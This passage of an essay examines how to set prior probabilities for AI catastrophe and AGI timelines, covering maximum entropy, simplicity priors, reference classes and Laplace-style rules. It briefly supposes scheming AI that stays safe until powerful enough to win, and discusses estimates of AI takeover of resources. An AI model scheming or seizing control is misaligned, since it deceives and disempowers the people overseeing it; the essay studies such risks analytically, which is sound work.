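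The two rules differ once we know something. In Jaynes's best-known example, we know only that the throws of a certain die average 4.5, whereas a fair die averages 3.5. Many distributions fit this. The die might land on 4 half the time and on 5 half the time, but that distribution has an entropy of only 1 bit, and it excludes four faces without any reason. The distribution with the highest entropy has the form

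pᵢ = e^(λi) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and we choose λ to make the average 4.5. Each face is then about 1.45 times as likely as the face one lower.

| Face | Fair die | Die that averages 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 34.7% |

The entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 2.33, which is the smallest drop that the information allows.

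Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, used a counting argument to explain why we should expect a real die to behave like this. Of all possible sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5, more have roughly the frequencies in the table than any other set of frequencies. A set whose entropy is 0.05 bits lower can occur in about 2^50 (a million billion) times fewer ways.

Like the counting arguments about AI goals, this one needs a reason to treat the sequences alike. Jaynes accepted that the prediction holds only if we have included every constraint that affects the die. By 1900, physicists knew that a method equivalent to maximum entropy gave the wrong values for properties such as heat capacity. The measured entropy was always lower than predicted, so a constraint on the particles must have been missing from the calculation. The missing constraint was that their energy could take only certain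 values, a discovery that led to quantum theory. Jaynes therefore considered the rule most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure reveals missing information.

Physicists could discover the failure because they could repeat their measurements. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, so we couldn't find a missing constraint this way. Jaynes also warned that the rule makes reliable predictions only when the distribution has a very sharp peak, as it does for the average behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules. A distribution over three or four possible futures has no comparable peak.

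### From 45% to 30% on the same information

Suppose we know only that there is a 90% chance that someone will build superhuman AI, and assume again that no weaker system could cause a catastrophe. If the only possible outcomes of building it are "superhuman AI goes well" and "superhuman AI causes a catastrophe", maximum entropy divides the 90% equally between them, so catastrophe gets 45%. But we could also split the good outcome by whether people go on governing themselves or a benevolent AI governs them. Maximum entropy then divides the 90% equally among three outcomes, and catastrophe gets 30%.

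| List of outcomes | No superhuman AI | Goes well | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Four outcomes | 10% | 30% + 30% | 30% |

This is partition dependence again. The information fixed the 10% but left the split of the remaining 90% as open as before. Each row has the highest entropy only on its own list of outcomes. Merging the two good outcomes in the second row gives 10%, 60% and 30%, which has an entropy of 1.30 bits on the three-outcome list, compared with 1.37 for the first row.

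The answers differ because "spread out" has no meaning until we choose a base measure, written μ, which gives each outcome a weight. The general formula for entropy is

H_μ = −Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / μᵢ)

The ordinary formula is the special case in which every item on the list has the same weight. Dividing the good outcome in two therefore doubles its total weight. In the AI example, maximum entropy always gives

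P(catastrophe) = 0.9 × (weight of catastrophe) / (weight of catastrophe + weight of going well)

| Weight of catastrophe : weight of going well | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 : 99 | 0.9% |
| 1 : 2 | 30% |
| 1 : 1 | 45% |
| 9 : 1 | 81% |

With no constraints, the rule returns the base measure. If the weights add up to 1, H_μ is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the probabilities equal the weights. Suppose the base measure gives catastrophe 20% and no catastrophe 80%. Relative to those weights, a 50-50 estimate has an entropy of −0.32 bits and the 20-80 estimate has an entropy of zero, so the 20-80 estimate counts as more spread out.

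Maximum entropy finds the smallest change to μ that fits the information. This helps someone who already has a starting point and learns something new, but it can't supply the starting point. Anyone who says that 20% is further from ignorance than 50% has already given catastrophe and its absence equal weight.

Jaynes recognised this problem in 1968. For a continuous quantity such as a length or a date, he defined entropy relative to a measure m(x), and noted that m(x) is, up to a constant factor, the prior for complete ignorance. He hoped to find it through symmetry, as he did with units of time, by looking for a prior that stays the same when the problem is restated in an equivalent form.

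One of Jaynes's examples is a jar of an unknown compound. If one small sample dissolves in water, a chemist will be nearly sure that the next one will too. But if we start by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3. Jaynes used a symmetry argument to derive a different prior, concentrated near 0% and 100%, which matches the chemist's judgment. He added that treating all rates as equally likely would be right for someone who already knew that both results were possible, so two people who say they know nothing about a success rate can need different priors.

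He concluded that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior unless the person also specifies which changes to the problem would make no difference. For AI catastrophe, nobody has found a set of such changes that would determine the probability.

### Judy Benjamin

Other critics argue that the rule goes wrong even when everyone accepts the starting point. The best-known example, from Van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), uses the main character of the film *Private Benjamin*.

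1. Judy Benjamin is lost during a war game. The area has a Blue half, which is friendly, and a Red half, which belongs to the enemy. Each half contains a headquarters area and a second area.
2. She has no idea where she is, so she gives each of the four areas 25%, and Blue as a whole 50%.
3. An officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, there is a 3/4 chance that she is in the headquarters area.
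4. She takes this information into account by making the smallest possible change to her probabilities, as measured by relative entropy.

The probability that she is in Blue rises from 50% to about 53%, even though the officer has said nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue.

| Area | Before the message | After, if Blue stays the same | After, by maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, second area | 25% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
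| Red, headquarters | 25% | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Blue | 50% | 50% | 53.2% |

Blue's probability increases because the rule looks for the smallest change, and dividing Red 3 to 1 instead of equally counts as a smaller change when Red has less probability. Keeping Blue at 50% gives a total change of 0.094 bits, while moving a little probability to Blue reduces it to 0.091. If the officer says 7/8 instead of 3/4, Blue rises to about 58%, and as his number approaches certainty, Blue approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to be engaging in wishful thinking, which gets worse as the danger increases.

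The same thing happens with conditional estimates of AI risk. Suppose we give a 50% chance to nobody building superhuman AI, 25% to someone building it and things going well, and 25% to catastrophe. An expert then says, "I don't know whether anyone will build it, but if someone does, there is a 75% chance of catastrophe." Updating by maximum entropy raises the chance that nobody builds it to 53%. If the expert says 25% instead, that chance rises by exactly the same amount. We can't explain both increases by expecting companies to hold back, which might be a reasonable response to the alarming estimate but not to the reassuring one.

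Peter Williams, who had defended the rule, replied with the extreme case, and van Fraassen included the reply in a footnote. In that case, the officer is certain that if Judy is in Red, she is in the headquarters area, which rules out one of the four areas. The other three were equally likely and two of them are Blue, so ordinary conditioning with Bayes' theorem also gives Blue a probability of 2/3. If small changes in the officer's number should have small effects, the probability of Blue must start rising before he is certain. Van Fraassen thought this might be the beginning of the justification the rule needed.

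Philosophers still disagree about the answer. *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) offers an analysis meant to make sense of the odd result. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Richard Jeffrey's older extension of Bayes' theorem can handle the case. Under Jeffrey's rule, Judy can keep Blue at 50% and divide Red 3 to 1, as in the middle column of the table.

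A good answer should probably depend on how the officer got his information. If he would have sent the same message wherever Judy was, the message is no evidence about whether she is in Blue. The entropy calculation can account for this only if someone adds it as a further constraint, which requires working out the answer first.

### Conflicts with Bayes' theorem

Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, discusses a related objection that he had made with his colleague Friedman. We can see how it works with Jaynes's die:

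1. Before learning the average, we give each face 1/6, so the chance of a 3 or a 4 is 1/3.
2. If we learn that the average is 4.5, the chance of a 3 or a 4 falls to 28%. If we learn that it is 2.5, the chance also falls to 28%.
3. In fact, any average other than 3.5 makes a 3 or a 4 less likely than 1/3.
4. Our present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities we might have after learning more, weighted by how likely we are to learn each thing.
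5. If we thought there was any chance of learning an average other than 3.5, our present probability would therefore have to be below 1/3.
6. It is exactly 1/3, so we must already be certain that the average is 3.5.

We started out knowing nothing about the die and ended up certain that its average is the same as a fair die's. A defender can reply that such an average is a constraint on our probabilities, not an event, so it doesn't need a probability of its own. Shimony rejected an early defence of Jaynes by Hobson. The defender's reply is also hard to apply to AI, where the information usually comes from someone's report or survey, and we can wonder beforehand what it will contain.

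The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld extended the objection to cases like Judy Benjamin's and showed that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose we know that a die averages 3.5, so maximum entropy makes every face equally likely, and then learn that the latest throw was odd. Bayes' theorem gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. If we instead maximise entropy using both facts, we get about 22%, 32% and 47%, because the expected value must still be 3.5.

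The defenders can rightly reply that we shouldn't use the average as a constraint on the odd throws, because it describes the die's throws in general and we have no reason to expect it to hold for the odd ones alone. But the user has to decide which facts still apply, because the entropy formula doesn't determine that, and with AI, people would disagree about it too.

The philosopher Jon Williamson, a leading defender of maximum entropy, accepts that it can conflict with Bayes' theorem and would follow maximum entropy when they conflict. He recommends spread-out probabilities partly out of caution, since people who hold extreme beliefs tend to take bigger risks. This is a reason to avoid 0.1% and 99.9% without evidence, but it doesn't help us choose between 45% and 30%. More than one action might also look cautious, because stopping AI development and continuing it both carry risks.

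Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, interprets the rule as a strategy in a game. A forecaster announces probabilities for the next throw of a die, and an opponent then chooses the die's actual probabilities, provided its throws average 4.5. The logarithmic score determines the forecaster's penalty. With Jaynes's probabilities, the average penalty is 2.33 bits whatever the opponent does, and any other announcement risks a larger one. Grünwald and Dawid, who list van Fraassen, Shimony and Seidenfeld among the rule's critics, extend this interpretation to other ways of scoring.

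This is probably the best defence, because it doesn't require the die to land with any particular frequencies. Grunwald uses it to separate different ways of applying the resulting probabilities, which in many cases avoids the dependence on how we describe the problem. But the forecaster still has to know which questions the game scores. The safest announcement gives catastrophe 45% if the game scores only whether AI goes well, but 30% if it also scores who governs afterwards. People who care about different questions would therefore choose different baselines.

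### Humbali and the date of superhuman AI

Appeals to entropy also come up in arguments about when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote an imaginary dialogue about a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, using comparisons with brains and evolution, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. A character named Eliezer expects AGI sooner. A character named Humbali tells him that humility should move him towards the later date:

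1. Eliezer puts more probability than Open Philanthropy on the years before 2050.
2. His forecast is therefore concentrated in fewer years, and has lower entropy.
3. He might be wrong.
4. To the extent that he might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, which means a more spread-out forecast and a later median.

Eliezer replies by asking about a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. Someone might arrive at it by noting that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and guessing that it will take about as long again. This forecast is far more spread out than Humbali's. But it implies a chance of roughly 99% that nobody will build AGI in the next 1,000 years, and Humbali admits that he would call anyone who said so overconfident. He then decides that his own median, 30 years away, reflects about as much uncertainty as anyone could have.

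A uniform distribution shows why this happens. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year up to some limit:

| Limit | Entropy | Chance of AGI within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 6.6 bits | 100% |
| 10,000 years | 13.3 bits | 1% |
| 1,000,000 years | 19.9 bits | 0.01% |

The 10,000-year forecast leaves the year of AGI's arrival very uncertain, but it implies only a 1% chance that AGI will arrive within 100 years. For that yes-or-no question, the forecast's entropy is 0.08 bits out of a possible 1, so whether it looks uncertain or confident depends on the question.

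If only AGI could cause an AI catastrophe, a person who spreads AGI's arrival evenly over 10,000 years has to put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 below 1% before considering any facts about whether AI is safe.

Humbali goes wrong in his treatment of the base measure. He gives every year equal weight, but he could have given equal weight to time ranges with the same ratio between their endpoints, as Jaynes did. Between 1 and 10,000 years from now, the ranges 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000 would then each get 25%, and the chance of AGI within a century would be 50%. If he sets no upper limit, giving every year equal weight doesn't produce a forecast, because he can always spread the probability over more years.

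Symmetry doesn't justify equal weights for the years either, because 2030 and 9030 aren't interchangeable the way two cards in a shuffled pack are. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI today, but we don't know what people will be doing in 9030.

Humbali is also wrong that doubt always makes a forecast more spread out. Someone who discovers a mistake should return to what they believed before they made it. Suppose a doctor is fairly sure that a patient has a cold, until a strange blood test makes her consider six rare diseases. If she then learns that the laboratory mixed up the samples, she goes back to being fairly sure that it is a cold, so discovering the error has lowered the entropy of her beliefs.

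By the end of the dialogue, Humbali calls his forecast the "base rate" that everyone else should return to when they doubt their own reasoning. In an earlier scene, set in 1988, he used the same argument about a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec, claiming that humility required people to centre their forecasts on 2010. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is one-sided, since Yudkowsky wrote both sides of the dialogue, and he makes clear that Open Philanthropy never argued as Humbali does. But people who call a forecast overconfident sometimes treat a familiar estimate as if it represented ignorance. In terms of the mixing formula, Humbali gives a reason to lower w, the trust in a person's model, but doesn't justify his choice of b, the baseline.

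### How the forecasts have held up

A median around 2050 now looks much too late. Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that dates in the 2050s no longer seem plausible, and that most of the discussion is now about dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

Most of the error came from the forecast's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual improvement was about 200% a year, or a tripling. Including growth in computing power, the model assumed that effective computation would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. A millionfold increase takes about 11 years at the assumed rate and about 6 at the actual one. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, moves its estimate from 2043 to 2030.

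So someone who followed Humbali's advice in 2021 would have moved in the wrong direction. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that all of Yudkowsky's reasoning was right. He doubted that anyone could usefully forecast AI by extrapolating computation, but Alexander finds that the trends have mostly continued. Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to replace the current one if AI took until the 2050s, and none has so far. He was right that the forecast was too late, but the existing approach has been faster than Cotra assumed.

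The case also shows that a wide forecast can be overconfident. Cotra's forecast covered many decades, but it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for using single numbers for important but very uncertain quantities, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Including that uncertainty would have added probability to the early dates as well as the late ones.

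### Weighting hypotheses by simplicity

Some people on Yudkowsky's side of this dispute think that a person in doubt should return to a prior based on simplicity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea a precise form in the 1960s. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that generates observations, written as a string of 0s and 1s. A program that is k bits long gets a weight of 2^−k, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin k times. A 10-bit program therefore gets eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. The prior weight of a series of observations x is

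M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with x. (The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, so their weights never add up to more than 1.) Evan Hubinger's method of counting programs follows the same principle, because a shorter rule leaves more of the memory free to vary.

Unlike equal probabilities for every sequence, this prior lets people learn from experience. Suppose companies have released 1,000 AI systems and all of them were safe. A short program can generate "safe" forever, while a typical irregular sequence of 1,000 results takes about 1,000 bits to write down. The program "safe 1,000 times, then dangerous" also fits the record, but it has to include the number 1,000. If including that number takes 10 extra bits, the program gets about a thousandth of the weight of "always safe".

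But people who worry about scheming have a different hypothesis in mind, that AI systems are safe until they are powerful enough to win, and dangerous afterwards. In a programming language with a short command for "powerful enough to win", this hypothesis might take only two more bits to express than "always safe". If we compare only these two hypotheses, the chance that systems will turn dangerous is then 20%. In a language that needs 10 extra bits, the chance is about 0.1%. The 1,000 safe releases fit both hypotheses, so they don't help us choose between these figures.

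Defenders of simplicity usually answer with the invariance theorem. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x in language A, and K_B(x) the length in language B. If both languages are universal, meaning that they can express any computation, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

To prove this, we write an interpreter in language A that runs programs from language B. Putting the interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so the shortest A program is longer than the shortest B program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Since c doesn't depend on x, the choice of language makes little difference to the length of the shortest description of a very long record of data.

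For one question with little direct evidence, however, even a small constant can reverse the answer. Suppose for simplicity that one program leads to safety and another to catastrophe, and that changing the language changes the length of each by only 5 bits:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program for safety | 10 bits | 15 bits |
| Length of the program for catastrophe | 15 bits | 10 bits |
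| Prior probability of catastrophe | 3% | 97% |

Both columns are consistent with the theorem. Real interpreters are usually much longer than 5 bits. With a constant of 100 bits, the theorem would allow the odds from two languages to differ by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60.

Either outcome can also seem simple in ordinary language. "Humanity has survived every new technology so far, and will survive this one" continues a familiar pattern, and so does "the most capable species takes control, as humans did". Each statement is short because "technology" and "capable" already group the cases the speaker considers alike.

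Solomonoff's rule gives weight to programs that reproduce everything we have observed, and a claim about one event doesn't do that. The similar lengths of "AI will cause a catastrophe" and "AI will not cause a catastrophe" therefore don't justify a probability close to 50%. The shortest suitable program might contain the laws of physics and a description of the early universe, and we couldn't tell from its length whether running it would produce a history with an AI catastrophe. Nor can anyone calculate the exact total weight of all the programs, even with unlimited time, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually produce a given output.

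Choosing the simplest possible language doesn't solve this either, since we would need another language to measure its simplicity. A language that scientists have found useful, such as the mathematics of physics, is a sensible choice for predicting how planets move. But physics has no short expression for "human control" or "safe", and people would have to agree on how to define these terms before they could compare the lengths of any descriptions that use them.

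Simplicity weights can also serve as the base measure for maximum entropy. With no other constraints, maximizing entropy then gives the simplicity prior. In the example with two languages, the state of greatest uncertainty would be a 3% chance of catastrophe for someone using language A and a 97% chance for someone using language B.

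## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

Another way to find a starting probability is to ask how often similar events have happened before. That frequency is called a base rate, and the past events make up a reference class. The base rate for AI catastrophe depends on which past events we count as similar. Superhuman AI would be a new technology, and no new technology has wiped out humanity. We could also compare it to humans arriving in new places, since it too would be more intelligent than anyone already there. About half of the world's species of large animals died out after humans arrived.

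### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite advice on whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there.

In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. If we had reliable records of Englishmen with tuberculosis, we would use those for John Smith. Without them, we can't use the rule to choose between "Englishmen" and "people with tuberculosis", because neither class is part of the other. Narrowing the class also leaves less data. If we add Smith's age, job and address, he is soon the only member. The narrowest class for superhuman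 AI has no past members.

Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that every major account of probability has its own version of the reference class problem, though people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. Laplace's definition counts equally possible cases, so it requires a choice about how to divide them. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief can pick a number without naming any class, but then has to explain why anyone should rely on it. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't determine which facts should constrain it.

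Statisticians can reduce the problem of choosing a comparison class when they make many predictions at once, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*. The same paper concludes that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case, and an AI catastrophe is an individual case.

### Why forecasters start from base rates anyway

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members, including a curriculum expert named Seymour, estimated that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour how similar teams had done. Seymour estimated that 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, as Kahneman recounts in an excerpt published by McKinsey Quarterly. Seymour also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Collins reports in *The outside view* that the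 book took eight years and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to mistakenly treat each problem as unique and base forecasts on their plans and the scenarios they can imagine. They call this the "inside view". The "outside view" starts from the statistics of similar cases. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, also found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

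Base rates also guard against a mistaken kind of humility. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes and thinks being 99% sure that nothing will happen would be overconfident, so he answers 5%. The geological estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower than his answer.

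Kahneman and Ed both had an obvious comparison class. Seymour knew of other curriculum teams, and geologists can date earlier eruptions. Base rates work in such cases, which is a good reason to look for one for AI, but we still have to decide what to do when several classes are plausible and their frequencies differ a thousandfold.

### Six reference classes for superhuman AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for human extinction and for takeover, which it defines as the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that superhuman AI would control. These classes give a chance of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and a share of resources ranging from 5% to 60%.

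The table lists his fifty-year estimates for extinction. His sixth class, governments and corporations, covers only control of resources.

| Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
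| AI systems to date | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The high figures come from the species class, whose arithmetic mean is more than a thousand times that of the known extinction risks. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, the known extinction risks the second most, and the other classes far less. Within each class, he starts by weighting the estimates equally, then gives less weight to those that largely repeat each other. He sometimes also adjusts the weights when his intuition strongly favours one estimate.

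Even with the weights settled, the result depends heavily on the type of average. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. For example, if one estimate is 10% and another is 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5% and their geometric mean about 0.1%. If the smaller estimate shrinks further, the arithmetic mean stays near 5% but the geometric mean keeps falling. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest value.

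For control of resources, Freitas-Groff's high figures come from AI's share of the economy, which averages 31% or 56%, depending on the type of mean. He extrapolated this share from consultants' estimates of how much work machines could automate. Governments and corporations average 20% or 29%, based on figures such as US government spending, which is about 44% of the country's output. But automating work isn't the same as controlling resources. A shop with automatic checkouts still belongs to its owner, and citizens can vote out a government that spends nearly half of what they produce. Freitas-Groff accepts that takeover in his sense could even be good for humanity. He expects the total existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, to lie between his extinction and control figures.

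He calls the study rough and non-academic, says he has probably left out some classes, and asks readers not to treat the results as final. Some of the numbers need correcting. In the class of AI systems to date, the geometric mean is higher than the top of the range, apparently because the fifty-year maximum repeats the ten-year one. His highest annual rate would give a fifty-year maximum of about 0.5%.

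The base rate for the product class depends heavily on how the event is defined. Manufacturers or regulators recall 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, but the estimated chance that a given car component kills its owner through a defect is about 3 in a billion. Anyone who uses this class has to decide which event is more like an AI catastrophe, though neither closely resembles one.

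### How many species count as intelligent

Freitas-Groff based much of the species class on the large animals that died out after humans spread around the world. Great apes and other primates are also intelligent, with large brains and the ability to use tools, but he knows of no case in which one of them drove another species extinct. So he also divided the figure for humans by the number of great ape species or of all primate species. He repeated the calculation for genera, which are groups of closely related species.

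| Newcomers included in the class | Share of species lost per newcomer | Share of genera lost per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| All great apes (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.3% | 17% |
| All primates (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Every figure in a column describes the same extinctions. The 17% figure, about 1 in 6, is also the top of Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction. Choosing "humans only" means assuming that AI will resemble us in whatever made us so destructive, while choosing "all primates" means assuming that an intelligent newcomer is usually harmless. Freitas-Groff cites a related observation by Carlsmith that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice.

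The comparison also requires a judgment about time scale. Humans took tens of thousands of years to cause these extinctions. If AI acts at the pace of a biological species, it will cause almost none in fifty years. If its effects depend on how much computation it performs, it could fit the equivalent of all human history into those fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave the two assumptions equal weight, which lowers the share of resources he expects AI to take in fifty years from 12% to 6%.

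The case for using this class is that most arguments for AI risk concern intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to seek resources and push others aside, we should see this in animals. The case against is that humans killed other species largely by hunting them, bringing in diseases and clearing land, and that those species had no part in designing humans, whereas humans design AI. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the class underestimates the risk, because AI could improve itself and become far more intelligent than any animal.

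### When the event has never happened

No past invention has caused human extinction, so the observed frequency in this comparison class is zero. But that doesn't prove that the next invention will be safe, so we need a rule for estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

The oldest is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace assumed that an event has a fixed but unknown chance of happening on each trial, and that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand. After n trials without the event, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens on the next trial. This is the same as adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Norton recounts how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, which gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the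 sun will rise tomorrow.

A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior or Beta(0.5, 0.5), starts with half an imaginary trial of each outcome and gives 0.5/(n + 1). Freitas-Groff used this version. He picked from a list of historic inventions those for which he could construct a story of how they could cause extinction. His results imply that he counted about 80 individual inventions, or 9 distinct categories. When he estimated the number from the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk, he got about 7.

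*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses a rule that allows for the possibility that an event can never happen. We can derive it by giving that possibility an initial probability of 50% and using Laplace's rule for the other 50%. After n trials without the event, the probability that it happens on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)².

| Rule | After 7 safe inventions | After 80 safe inventions |
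|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/9, or 11% | 1/82, or 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/8, or 6.3% | 0.5/81, or 0.6% |
| Haldane | 1/81, or 1.2% | 1/6,724, or 0.015% |

The highest figure is about 750 times the lowest, and every cell describes the same history, in which no invention has caused human extinction.

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior also give the first threatening invention a 50% chance of causing extinction. Before any of 80 such inventions, someone using Laplace's rule would have put the chance of surviving them all at 1 in 81. Few people would accept that prior if they had to state it in advance. For this reason, Freitas-Groff thinks his extinction estimates from this class are too high and suggests treating them as roughly an upper bound.

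A short record can't rule out a high risk. If each invention had a 48% chance of causing extinction, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving seven of them. For the chance of surviving 80 inventions to be 1%, the risk from each would have to be 5.6%.

If we count years instead of inventions, the answer depends on how long a trial is. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial, so she gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before any observations, Ada would have given a 50% chance of an earthquake within a decade, and Byron 91%.

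Sevilla and Erdil remove the conflict by dividing time into ever shorter trials. After T years without an event, the chance that it happens in the next t years becomes

P = t / (T + t)

This formula gives the same answer in days as in decades. But we still have to choose when to start counting. Here it is for human extinction from any cause in the next 50 years:

| Start of the count | Years survived (T) | Chance of extinction in the next 50 years |
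|---|---|---|
| Origin of our species | 300,000 | 0.02% |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 17% |
| First nuclear weapon | 81 | 38% |
| Start of AI research | 70 | 42% |

Someone who thinks the danger will begin only with superhuman AI has to set T to zero, and the formula then gives 100% for any period, however short. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly when the record is short and we have good reason to expect a long wait, because it includes an imaginary occurrence of the event. The 300,000-year count avoids this problem, but for most of those years no technology existed that could have killed everyone.

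### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to repair Laplace's rule for the related question of when someone will build AGI. The field of AI began in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

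Davidson replaced the fixed assumptions in the rule with four choices:

- when to start counting;
- what counts as a trial, such as a year or a certain increase in computing power;
- the probability of success on the first trial;
- how quickly repeated failures should lower that probability.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and the rest of Laplace's rule is unchanged, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). In Laplace's rule, N is 2. Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, using one-year trials, is 1/300. After 64 years without success, the chance of AGI in the next year is then 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is about 4%.

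To choose the first-trial probability, he went back to reference classes. One consists of ambitious technologies that scientists were explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He used comparisons like this to arrive at a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, though he describes all the arguments for it as fairly weak. The method does remove the trivial dependence on whether trials are counted in months or years. For example, if we decide that a new field has a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years, we can divide those years into trials of any length and set the first-trial probability to match.

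Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 depends on what counts as a trial. Under his central assumptions, counting years gives 4%, counting researchers' work gives 8%, and counting computing power gives 15%. The last two are higher because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing quickly. He combined these into an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* rejects the approach entirely, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability could tell us anything about later ones.

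Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 now looks out of date, as does Cotra's median of about 2050. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI and presented the figure as a prior that such evidence could change. That evidence has since changed a great deal, and someone who treated the base rate as a final answer would have missed this.

We can apply the same formula to extinction by using threatening inventions as the trials:

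| Probability for the first threatening invention | After 7 safe inventions | After 80 safe inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 11% | 1.2% |
| 1/100 | 0.93% | 0.56% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.099% | 0.093% |

If the first-trial probability is low, the arbitrary choice between counting 7 inventions and counting 80 hardly matters. But the answer then depends almost entirely on that probability, which is the kind of number we hoped to get from the base rate.

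### Whether any class fits AI

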